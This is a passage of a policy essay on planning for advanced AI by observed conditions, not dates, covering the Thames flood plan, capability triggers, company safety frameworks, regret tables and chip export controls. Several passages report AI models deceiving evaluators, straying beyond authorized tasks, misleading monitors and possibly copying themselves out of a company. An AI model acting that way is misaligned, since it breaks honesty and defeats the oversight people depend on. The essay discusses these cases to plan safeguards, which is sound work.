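A country whose weapons are one year ahead of a rival's can't dominate that rival, but one whose weapons are more than a century ahead probably could, if it had time to build them as well as invent them. So a planner who knows only that two countries are seven months apart doesn't know whether the leader can gain a decisive advantage, and a precise date for AGI wouldn't help much.

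The rate also affects the case for slowing down. In a fast takeoff, Cotra would welcome a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before dealing with the technology of 2200. Someone who expects no takeoff would see the same delay mostly as a loss.

### Causes in both directions

Cotra notes that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later date for automated science, as Forethought also assumes. This may be because both the arrival and the takeoff are slow if each improvement in AI is hard to find. Deliberately delaying AI wouldn't make the improvements harder to find, so it wouldn't necessarily slow the takeoff. If two governments stopped AI research until 2035 but let factories keep making chips, researchers would restart with far more computing power, and the takeoff could be faster than it would have been in 2028.

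What a late date implies therefore depends on why it is late:

| Why AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2028 | Takeoff | America's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements are harder to find | Probably slower | Shrinks if China catches up on chips |
| Governments agree to wait | As fast as in 2028 or faster, unless they also control the takeoff | Depends on whether both sides really stop |
| A war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips | Probably slower until new factories open | Could disappear if China has its own factories |

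The configuration also changes the date. Companies and countries that are racing spend more and take fewer precautions, so AI arrives sooner. This links the two forecasts. Suppose a race is as likely as not, and AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if there is a race and a 20% chance if there isn't. If AI does arrive by 2028, the chance that there was a race is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. If it arrives later, the chance is 33%. A planner who prepares for an early arrival should therefore expect to deal with racing developers, and a diplomat who ends the race also makes an early arrival less likely.

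Delay can in turn let rivals catch up. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on releasing the best models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing ones. The size of this effect depends on how long the limits last and what they cover. In June, two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Even if all of the company's research had stopped too, which it didn't, the pause would have used up about 9% of a seven-month lead, while a year-long halt that China didn't join would use up all of it.

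The two effects can reinforce each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows its lead is small takes fewer precautions. A government that slows its own companies for safety could therefore leave them with a smaller lead and a stronger reason to skip precautions afterward. An agreement that slows both sides avoids this problem, if both keep to it.

### Are configurations easier to forecast than dates?

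If nobody can forecast configurations better than dates, planning by configuration just replaces one guess with another. Two sets of events in 2026 provide a small test of whether anyone can.

On June 2, the Trump administration issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government on new models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. The company couldn't block only foreign users on short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

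The government was worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. DW reports that the government lifted the remaining controls about three weeks after the original letter.

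Very little of this was foreseeable in May. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the administration had loudly promised not to interfere with exports of American AI models. The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. According to S&P Global (2026), other agencies didn't review the letter, so their officials may have had no warning.

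One analyst did predict the general direction. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the analyst recalls arguing, when Trump signed the June order, that the "voluntary" process was really compulsory licensing. By June 26, Anthropic had lost permission to offer Fable, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. The forecast was good, but it wasn't specific enough for a hospital using Fable to know that it needed a replacement by the evening of June 12.

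The timing of the talks between the United States and China was much easier to predict, and few forecasts of AI progress have been as accurate as the one in CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). In May, it forecast that Presidents Trump and Xi would meet four times that year, and reported that Trump had invited Xi to the White House for September 24. Xi visited from September 23 to 25, the two met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

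It was harder to guess what the leaders would agree on. After the May summit, specialists interviewed for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the new channels for dialogue promising but uncertain. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) confirms that the two countries agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

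After the November meeting, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. Chinese state media used broader language. In Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding will work.

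There were also signs of rivalry that week. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Configurations can be as hard to define as AGI. If someone had predicted in May that the two countries would be "cooperating on AI" by December, nobody could now say for certain whether the prediction was right.

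Two episodes can't give a success rate, but they suggest that some features of a configuration are much easier to forecast than others. Chip factories and the ability to train leading models take years to build. American developers have made every model at the very top since 2023, so anyone who predicted each year that this would continue was right. Over the same period, respected date forecasts moved by years. The rules on who may use a model are at least as hard to predict as dates, because one official can change them in an afternoon.

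This advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. A planner who thinks AI could arrive in 2027 or 2045 has to forecast the date and then guess what the configuration will be. Planning for today's configuration avoids both guesses, but only if the planner can find out what it is. In early August, the administration reportedly finished its framework for releasing frontier models and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

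## Can a plan be triggered by observed conditions instead of dates?

A government that can measure conditions can prepare an action and start it when the measurement reaches an agreed value, whatever the year. London plans its flood defenses this way. They protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). When the agency drew up its plan, it knew that the sea would rise but not how fast.

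### Adaptive pathways

The Thames plan is an early example of a method that Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, developed for water management. Robust Decision Making tests a plan against many futures. Adaptive pathways add a schedule for changing the plan as the real future becomes clearer:

1. Planners set a minimum standard, such as a level of flood protection.
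2. For each possible action, they work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet the standard. This is the action's tipping point.
3. They map which actions could follow each tipping point. The result resembles a metro map, with several routes to the same destination and stations where a passenger can change lines.
4. They choose signposts to watch, and triggers at which the next action starts.
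5. They carry out the first actions and keep measuring.

In one illustrative map, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Action B would then work for only about five years, while actions A and D would work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action C would work that long in all but one scenario, so a planner who chooses it needs to watch for that scenario and be ready to switch to A, B or D.

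Planners still estimate when each tipping point will come, but Haasnoot and colleagues think a rough estimate is enough, such as "in about 50 years, and between 40 and 60." They tried the method on a model of the Rhine delta and concluded only that it deserved more testing. It's hard to prove that any planning method works, because we can't observe what would have happened over the same period under a different plan.

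### The Thames thresholds

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency closes it when a high tide or storm would send water over the walls upstream. The walls downstream have to hold back storm tides without it.

The thresholds below come from *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), and the deadlines come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. An "extreme water level" here has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any given year and is measured from the standard British zero point for heights.

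| Action | Threshold | Current deadline | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls by 0.3–0.6 m | Extreme water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 10–15 years of planning |
| Raise upstream walls by about 0.5 m | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2050 | Local riverside strategies due by 2030 |
| Upgrade or replace the Barrier | Extreme water level at the Barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 30 years from choosing an option in 2040 |

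The limit is 50 closures because engineers would have too little time to maintain a gate that closed more often. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency moves the deadlines earlier but keeps the same wall heights.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, in 2023, moved the upstream deadline from 2065 to 2050. Brand and Haigh attribute this partly to a better tool for projecting closures, which simulates tides, storm surges and improvements in forecasting. The agency still expected to need a future Barrier in 2070, but it moved the choice of one from 2050 to 2040. The extra decade allows enough time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. So the date of a decision can change because the work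 takes longer, even if the forecast for the sea stays the same.

Today's decisions can also stay the same when the forecast changes a lot. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, report that the planners first tested a worst case of 4.2 meters of extra water by 2100. An upgraded Barrier could cope with only about 2.3 meters, so the worst case would have required a permanent barrage across the river. Scientists later lowered the worst case to 2.7 meters, with 0.9 meters the most likely figure, and the near-term recommendations didn't change. Every route started with improvements to the existing defenses, so the planners could choose between routes later.

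The plan may still be running late. In August 2026, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in which anonymous officials said the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Frequent closures had worn it out faster than expected and interfered with repairs. Because a replacement has a lead time of 30 years, the decision would be due between 2020 and 2030, not by 2040. According to the same report, closures are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

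The agency can slow this down. *Before the flood* describes plans to halve the number of closures and improve forecasting, and quotes someone who is fairly confident that these steps and higher walls would keep the Barrier working until 2050 or 2060. But the officials are warning about worn machinery, which a planner who watched only the water level could miss.

### The lead-time rule

The lead time determines how far below the threshold the trigger has to be. Let x be the latest measurement, x\* the threshold, r the rise per year and L the lead time in years. If the rate stays constant, the time left is (x\* − x)/r. Work has to start when the time left equals the lead time:

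x\* − x = r × L.

In the Thames Estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018. If extreme water levels rise at the same rate as the average sea level, a 30-year project has to start when they are 42 mm below its threshold at the slower rate, or 108 mm below it at the faster one. If planners used the slower rate but the sea rose at the faster one, they would have less than 12 years to finish the project.

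AI capability has been growing by doublings instead of by a fixed amount each year. If it doubles every d months and a safeguard takes L months, capability will grow by a factor of

2^(L/d)

while people build the safeguard. They therefore have to start when capability is at the dangerous level divided by that factor.

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest measurements, it will double five times in that period, so work has to start 32-fold below the dangerous level. At the seven-month doubling that METR estimated in early 2025, the factor is only about six. If the dangerous level is a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), the results are:

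| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during the 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Time horizon at which work has to start | 5.2 hours | 28 hours |
| If work starts when models reach 27 hours | About 8.5 months late | About two weeks early |

The best public models have already reached 27 hours, so the planner needs to know the growth rate to tell whether there is still time. This means the plan contains a forecast even though it has no calendar date.

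An error in that forecast can be expensive. If the planner assumes a doubling time of seven months and the real one is 3.6, the safeguard will be late by

18 × (1 − 3.6/7) = 8.7 months.

With the opposite error, the safeguard will be ready 17 months early. Assuming the faster rate makes sense for a safeguard that costs little to keep idle, such as a team of trained inspectors. Planners need a more careful estimate if the safeguard would stop hospitals from using a good model during those 17 months.

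The planner can also shorten the lead time so that the plan depends less on the forecast. The Environment Agency wants to secure land for every Barrier option before choosing one, because land in the estuary is scarce and planning takes years. Similarly, a government could draft emergency rules and give inspectors security clearances now. If this cut the lead time from 18 months to six, the planner could set the trigger about three-fold below the dangerous level instead of 32-fold. Using the wrong doubling time would then make the safeguard three months late instead of nearly nine.

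### Triggers at AI companies

The leading AI companies already tie some safeguards to measured capabilities. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear internal triggers and have committed to withhold a model if the required safeguards aren't ready.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels require stronger protections as models become more dangerous. In May 2025, the company applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help people make biological or chemical weapons. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain threshold because proving that a model has crossed it could take longer than adding the safeguards.

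OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI has since rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking, and AISI's December tests supported that rating. A trigger that worked only at release would come too late for such a model, which could already break out of a company's own network.

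Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the lead-time rule. It defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets an alert below each level. The alert is supposed to go off if a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. This allows for the time between tests, but a safeguard that takes 18 months to build needs a much earlier alert than one that takes a week.

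Mengesha thinks these frameworks are too narrow. Each covers one company and treats each hazard separately, so nobody has an agreed response to a danger that crosses from one area to another. One example is a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Another is a model that copies itself out of a company but can't improve itself, which would leave everyone unsure how serious the situation was.

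OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test result can override a date. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

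OpenAI must have given something up by making this decision, which makes it better evidence than a promise. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it would do the same with more at stake. It also had a replacement soon, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the model's predecessor. Holding back a model for a year while losing customers to a rival would be a much harder test.

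### Dates and computing power in the law

The European Union's AI Act combines a measured trigger with dates that determine when its rules apply. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web, it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

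The measured trigger determines which models get the strictest rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

Fixed dates give companies time to prepare and regulators time to hire, but they stay the same even if the danger comes early. OpenAI shut down its compromised training service in July, 13 days before the Commission could use its new powers. If the law had tied those powers to a capability threshold, they might have started sooner, though only if the Commission had already hired people who could use them.

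Computing power is a convenient signpost because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it is a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

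California's AI transparency law, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the state counts operations the way Anthropic does, most of those Claude models fall below the line. The European threshold is ten times lower and may still catch them, but it too can miss capable models as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in August 2024 with about 2.8 × 10²³ two years later. To keep catching models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall sixfold every year.

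Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had usually been too high. An outsider using those estimates could have thought a model was above a legal threshold when it was below it. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate it, but it knows how much computing power it used, which outsiders can only estimate.

Computing power remains useful. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a regulator can use a count of operations to decide which models to test first. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The danger is treating a low count as proof that a model is safe. The Environment Agency reduces this kind of error by tracking ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and the number of people behind them.

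### Seeing the trigger in time

Some AI capabilities may appear too suddenly to give a warning. On AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's models went from always failing to succeeding in every completed run within one generation. If a government had planned to strengthen its networks when a model first succeeded, it would have had no lead time. It could get more warning from a measure that rises more gradually, such as the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, but someone would still have to estimate which length corresponds to a real danger.

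Reeder and Ranger faced a milder version of this problem. Nobody knew how much change the estuary's ecosystems could take. They recommend assuming thresholds, studying the ones that turn out to matter, and revising the plan. That works when there are decades to learn. With AI, a wrong guess in either direction can do lasting damage. Mengesha warns that false alarms make people distrust the trigger and push for looser standards, while a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed.

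Secrecy delays detection further. Anyone can measure the tide in the Thames, but companies keep their best AI models internal for a time before outsiders see them. Suppose evaluators test models every three months and companies keep each new model internal for another three. The planner would then have to allow up to 24 months for the 18-month safeguard. At the current pace, the trigger would have to be set about 100-fold below the dangerous level instead of 32-fold.

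Inspectors inside the companies could remove much of that delay. They would still have to interpret what they saw, which is difficult if models mislead the people monitoring them, as some employees have described. Where a government can't get inspectors in, it's safer to start slow safeguards on a fixed date than to wait for a signal that might never reach it.

### When a rival crosses the line first

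AI companies can change their thresholds when a competitor gets ahead, whereas the sea doesn't respond to the thresholds London sets. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. OpenAI's framework has had a similar provision since April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while others continued.

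Such clauses are defensible because a careful company prevents less harm by withholding a dangerous capability that a careless one already offers. A published condition is also more honest than an absolute promise that the company would break under pressure. But the argument about harm is weaker for theft or loss of control, because a second badly guarded model adds a new danger even if the first already exists. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can also set the standard for all of them.

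Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to let companies and governments coordinate before a crisis. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model escaping from a company's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for what they would do, including:

- the threshold that would make them act
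- the action they would take
- the money and staff they would commit to it

The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For example, an AI company might expect a cloud provider to shut down stolen copies of its model, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. It would be much safer to discover this in a drill than during an escape. The public could see the scenarios, but the authority could restrict access to the plans, so the registry might do little to help outsiders hold companies to them.

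Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its trigger condition was met. The bond would have to be large. If breaking a commitment were worth $1 billion to a company and the authority could prove the breach half the time, only a bond above $2 billion would make keeping the commitment worthwhile. When leadership in AI is at stake, a bond large enough to deter a breach may be too large for companies to accept.

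Mengesha thinks disclosure could help a lot even without legal force, and cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. This suggests that companies may coordinate better around a precise trigger than a vague one, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. The experiments give less support for disclosure itself, because a plan that reveals an intention to keep racing could persuade rivals to race too.

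A registry also takes time to set up. If legislation, staffing and the first drills took 18 months, then at the current pace models' time horizon would be 32 times today's before the authority had compared its first set of plans. A government that wants to use triggers of this kind therefore needs to start building the system to detect them before any trigger occurs.

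## Which recommendations hold across timelines, and which change?

A government waiting for a trigger still has to decide what to do now. Some measures are worth starting whatever happens, while others are worthwhile only if AI arrives late or only if few actors can build it. A planner can sort them by working out how much regret each would cause in each future.

### A regret table

Suppose a planner is weighing three options across four futures, in which AI arrives either early or late, with either few or many frontier actors. The first option is better security, which includes both guarding model weights, most useful when there are few actors, and repairing flaws in widely used software, most useful when there are many. The second is a central project that merges the leading companies. The third is student outreach, which recruits undergraduates into AI safety research.

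The payoffs in the table are invented, with the regret in parentheses.

| Option | Early, few actors | Early, many actors | Late, few actors | Late, many actors | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security | 6 (2) | 6 (0) | 6 (2) | 6 (1) | 2 |
| One central project | 8 (0) | 4 (2) | 7 (1) | 3 (4) | 4 |
| Student outreach | 1 (7) | 1 (5) | 8 (0) | 7 (0) | 7 |

Better security is a stable recommendation because it never scores more than two points below the best option, though it is itself the best in only one of the four futures. The value of the central project depends mainly on the number of actors. Going from few actors to many lowers its score by four points at either date, while a later arrival lowers it by only one. The value of student outreach depends on the date. A late arrival raises its score by six or seven points, and the number of actors hardly matters.

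Maximum regret does not depend on how likely each future is. If few and many actors are equally likely, a planner who is more than 77% sure of a late arrival should choose outreach over security. The central project beats security when the chance of few actors is above 50% if AI is certain to arrive early, or above 75% if it is certain to arrive late.

Maximum regret also depends on which options are compared. Removing student outreach would lower the central project's maximum regret from 4 to 3, because the best remaining option in the late, many-actor future would be worse.

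Nobody has real payoffs to put in such a table. The available evidence comes from people who have compared advice across futures, or who expect different futures but agree on advice.

### Cooperate, win the race or stop

In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis compared three broad strategies for governing transformative AI:

- Cooperative development: several developers continue under regulation, and try to get defenses such as better cybersecurity in place before dangerous AI spreads.
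- Strategic advantage: one country or a small alliance tries to build aligned AI first, under close government control.
- Global moratorium: governments halt development beyond certain capabilities, mainly by restricting computing power, until they have reliable safeguards.

The group took these strategies from the AI governance literature and discussions with experts. It then judged which would be preferable for each combination of arrival date and alignment difficulty, rated from 1 to 10. At levels 1–3, existing training methods are good enough. Levels 4–7 require techniques that are still experimental, such as probing a model's internal workings. At levels 8–10, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

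To isolate the effect of these two variables, the comparison starts from rough indifference between the strategies and assumes that all three are feasible. The main results are roughly these:

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage at first, then cooperative development | Cooperative development |
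| Very hard (8–10) | Global moratorium | Global moratorium, at least for the first ten years | Cooperative development |

The boundaries between these recommendations are blurry. If AI is extremely close, Convergence Analysis also sees a case for a moratorium when alignment is easy, because the world would have had almost no time to prepare for misuse. If AI is more than 20 years away, Convergence Analysis prefers cooperation however difficult alignment is, because researchers might find safer ways to build AI and countries might learn to work together.

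The date changes the advice in every row of the table, but some of that effect comes from takeoff speed. Like Forethought, Convergence Analysis expects slower takeoffs with later arrivals. Slow takeoffs favor cooperation because regulators and defenders have time to adapt. Fast takeoffs favor strategic advantage because a small lead can become a large one. A moratorium is most needed before a fast takeoff, but governments are more likely to have time to negotiate one before a slow takeoff.

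The best strategy also depends on the offense-defense balance. Cooperation works best if defensive technologies arrive before the weapons they are meant to stop. If attackers have the upper hand only temporarily, that favors strategic advantage, because whoever is ahead in AI can use that time to build defenses. The case for a moratorium is stronger if attack is likely to stay ahead of defense permanently.

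One reader objected that the comparison treats alignment difficulty as known. The reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard makes a moratorium the better choice, because misaligned AI would do far more harm than waiting. The reader also thought that racing made sense only for a country confident of winning and of using its victory well.

One of the comparison's authors replied that the preferences are conditional, because each one assumes that the date and difficulty are certain. The author agreed that using full probability distributions would probably favor a moratorium more heavily, but warned that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome, because it could slow the careful developers while others continued, leaving the world without defenses.

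A moratorium can be better than cooperation if it succeeds, yet not worth attempting if it is likely to fail. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 if alignment is easy and −100 if it is hard, and a successful moratorium is worth 4 either way. If h is the chance that alignment is hard, cooperation is worth 10 − 110h on average, so a moratorium that is sure to succeed is better when h is above about 5.5%. Now suppose a failed moratorium is 20 points worse than cooperation. If h is 20%, cooperation is worth −12 on average, a successful moratorium 4 and a failed one −32, so attempting a moratorium is better only if its chance of success is above about 56%.

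Convergence Analysis's table is useful for seeing why people prefer each strategy, but its entries are judgments rather than measurements. They also assume that all the strategies are equally feasible. Convergence Analysis considers a moratorium the hardest to get adopted, so some entries would change without that assumption.

### Advice with twelve months to go

How much time officials think they have can change their advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called "Two Moonshots," in which participants advised a fictional US president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

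Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

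The disagreement was only partly about timing. Whether being first gives a lasting advantage depends partly on how easily others can catch up, and two officials with the same deadline could disagree about that. Participants still focused on some of the same needs: a government able to judge technical claims about AI, and an agreed way for it to work with the companies.

Rich Girven of RAND describes the exercises as two-hour sessions. At the time of his account, RAND had run 52 of them across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per session. Six sessions on one scenario can show how people reason under pressure, but not whether their advice would work. All six groups also faced the same 12-month deadline. Giving half the groups ten years would better test the date's effect.

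Some advice from these exercises would be useful at any date. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, describe ten RAND sessions with 119 participants on the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. They propose monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, along with biological surveillance and early warning systems. A system that detects unusual outbreaks would also help against natural diseases, so a government that built one too early would still benefit.

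### What people with opposed timelines agree on

A recommendation is more likely to hold across timelines if people who expect very different futures agree on it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) bring together two groups that had published competing accounts of AI's future.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleague Thomas, from the *AI 2027* team, gave median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, for "strong AGI," which can do virtually everything humans can, but faster and cheaper. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

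They agreed on several policies:

- Fund research on alignment, but don't rely on it as the only defense against misaligned AI.
- Don't give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test models during and after training.
- Strengthen protections for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
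- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow what companies are doing.
- Watch for rapid AI progress happening in secret.
- Encourage useful AI products to spread through the economy, without forcing AI into everything as fast as possible.

Most of these policies help people find out what is happening or limit the damage if something goes wrong, which is useful in the future either group expects. For example, a government with good inspectors can tell whether AI is advancing slowly or fast.

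The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the two groups expected similar things over the next few years. Several of them had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. In their statement that November, they all expected that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029 and that the world would still look much the same in early 2029.

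A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought AI about that capable could well arrive before 2028, so the two groups no longer share a short-term forecast. Government expertise and audits still make sense, and are more urgent for anyone who accepts the earlier dates. Encouraging adoption is harder to defend if strong AGI is a year away, because companies may hand over important work before they know whether the systems are safe. Even then, organizations that defend computer networks would probably benefit from better AI.

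The two groups also support some of the same policies for different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan think other ways of controlling AI can do much of what alignment would do. The *AI 2027* group expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both would fund alignment research, but they could easily disagree about whether it deserves $100 million or $10 billion. The *AI 2027* group might let AI make important decisions once developers had rigorously shown that it was safe enough.

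*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's side, has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. The joint statement avoids that problem by covering only the policies both sides support.

More general agreements are easier to reach but less useful. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose that, to benefit from AI, people have to keep meaningful control over their lives alongside it, and rival countries need enough stability between them to make that possible. Those goals make sense in any future, but like Sullivan and Feldman's cross-world priorities, they leave most of the hard choices undecided.

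### Export controls

Limits on selling AI chips to China are a harder case because their value depends on both the arrival date and the ease of catching up. American policy has moved in both directions in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began deciding case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

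In November, the department tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, closing the gap described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the new licensing rule took effect on November 19.

The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), an American research organization, called disagreement over timelines fundamental to the policy of controls on China. If transformative AI is two or three years away, controls could stop China from using it on a large scale and give the United States and its allies an advantage. The case for controls is less clear if transformative AI is a decade or more away.

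Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) used the same reasoning to defend the January change. It argued that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and required chips that only the United States had. But if AI progress had reached a plateau, strict controls would mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. Rapid progress since the paper appeared in February has undermined the premise of a plateau. On this reasoning, the United States should now keep strict controls, provided that China needs American chips.

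If AI is very close, new controls on China's access to chips may come too late. A buyer needs roughly 6–12 months to obtain and install chips, and another 6–18 months to develop a model with them. A ban on chip sales imposed in December 2026 would therefore start to affect China's new models between December 2027 and mid-2029. Restrictions on rented chips can work faster because those chips are already running. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longest, perhaps five years, because they first have to reduce the number of chips China can make.

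China may also have enough chips for an early arrival. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, China has enough to match training runs of about 100,000 chips and may keep up as American companies move to 300,000–500,000. If the trend continues, a single leading model will need millions of chips by 2030, which China would find much harder to match. Kaplan's report that better algorithms have driven most recent progress makes that projection less certain, though companies would still need huge numbers of chips to run their models.

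In *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, David Manheim argues that chip production policy matters little at either extreme of AI timelines. If AI arrives soon, new factories won't be ready in time. TSMC's first Arizona factory, announced in May 2020, took about five years to start producing chips. If AI advances gradually, models will spread everywhere long before faster growth gives one country a decisive advantage, so the countries that use AI best will gain the most.

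A reader who works on chip policy replied that this leaves out the years between the two extremes, and thought controls mattered most for arrivals between 2025 and 2035. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, it can run ten times as many AI agents, even if their models are equally good. After further discussion, Manheim conceded that export controls probably matter but remained doubtful about chip production policy.

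Chip controls are more valuable when models are hard to copy, because China then needs its own computing power to develop an equivalent. If China can steal a model or cheaply imitate it, controls won't stop it from getting the model, but they will still limit how many copies it can run. Sullivan and Feldman note that people who prioritize frontier innovation tend to assume breakthroughs are hard to replicate, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume they are easy to replicate.

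The following advice seems to follow from combining the two variables:

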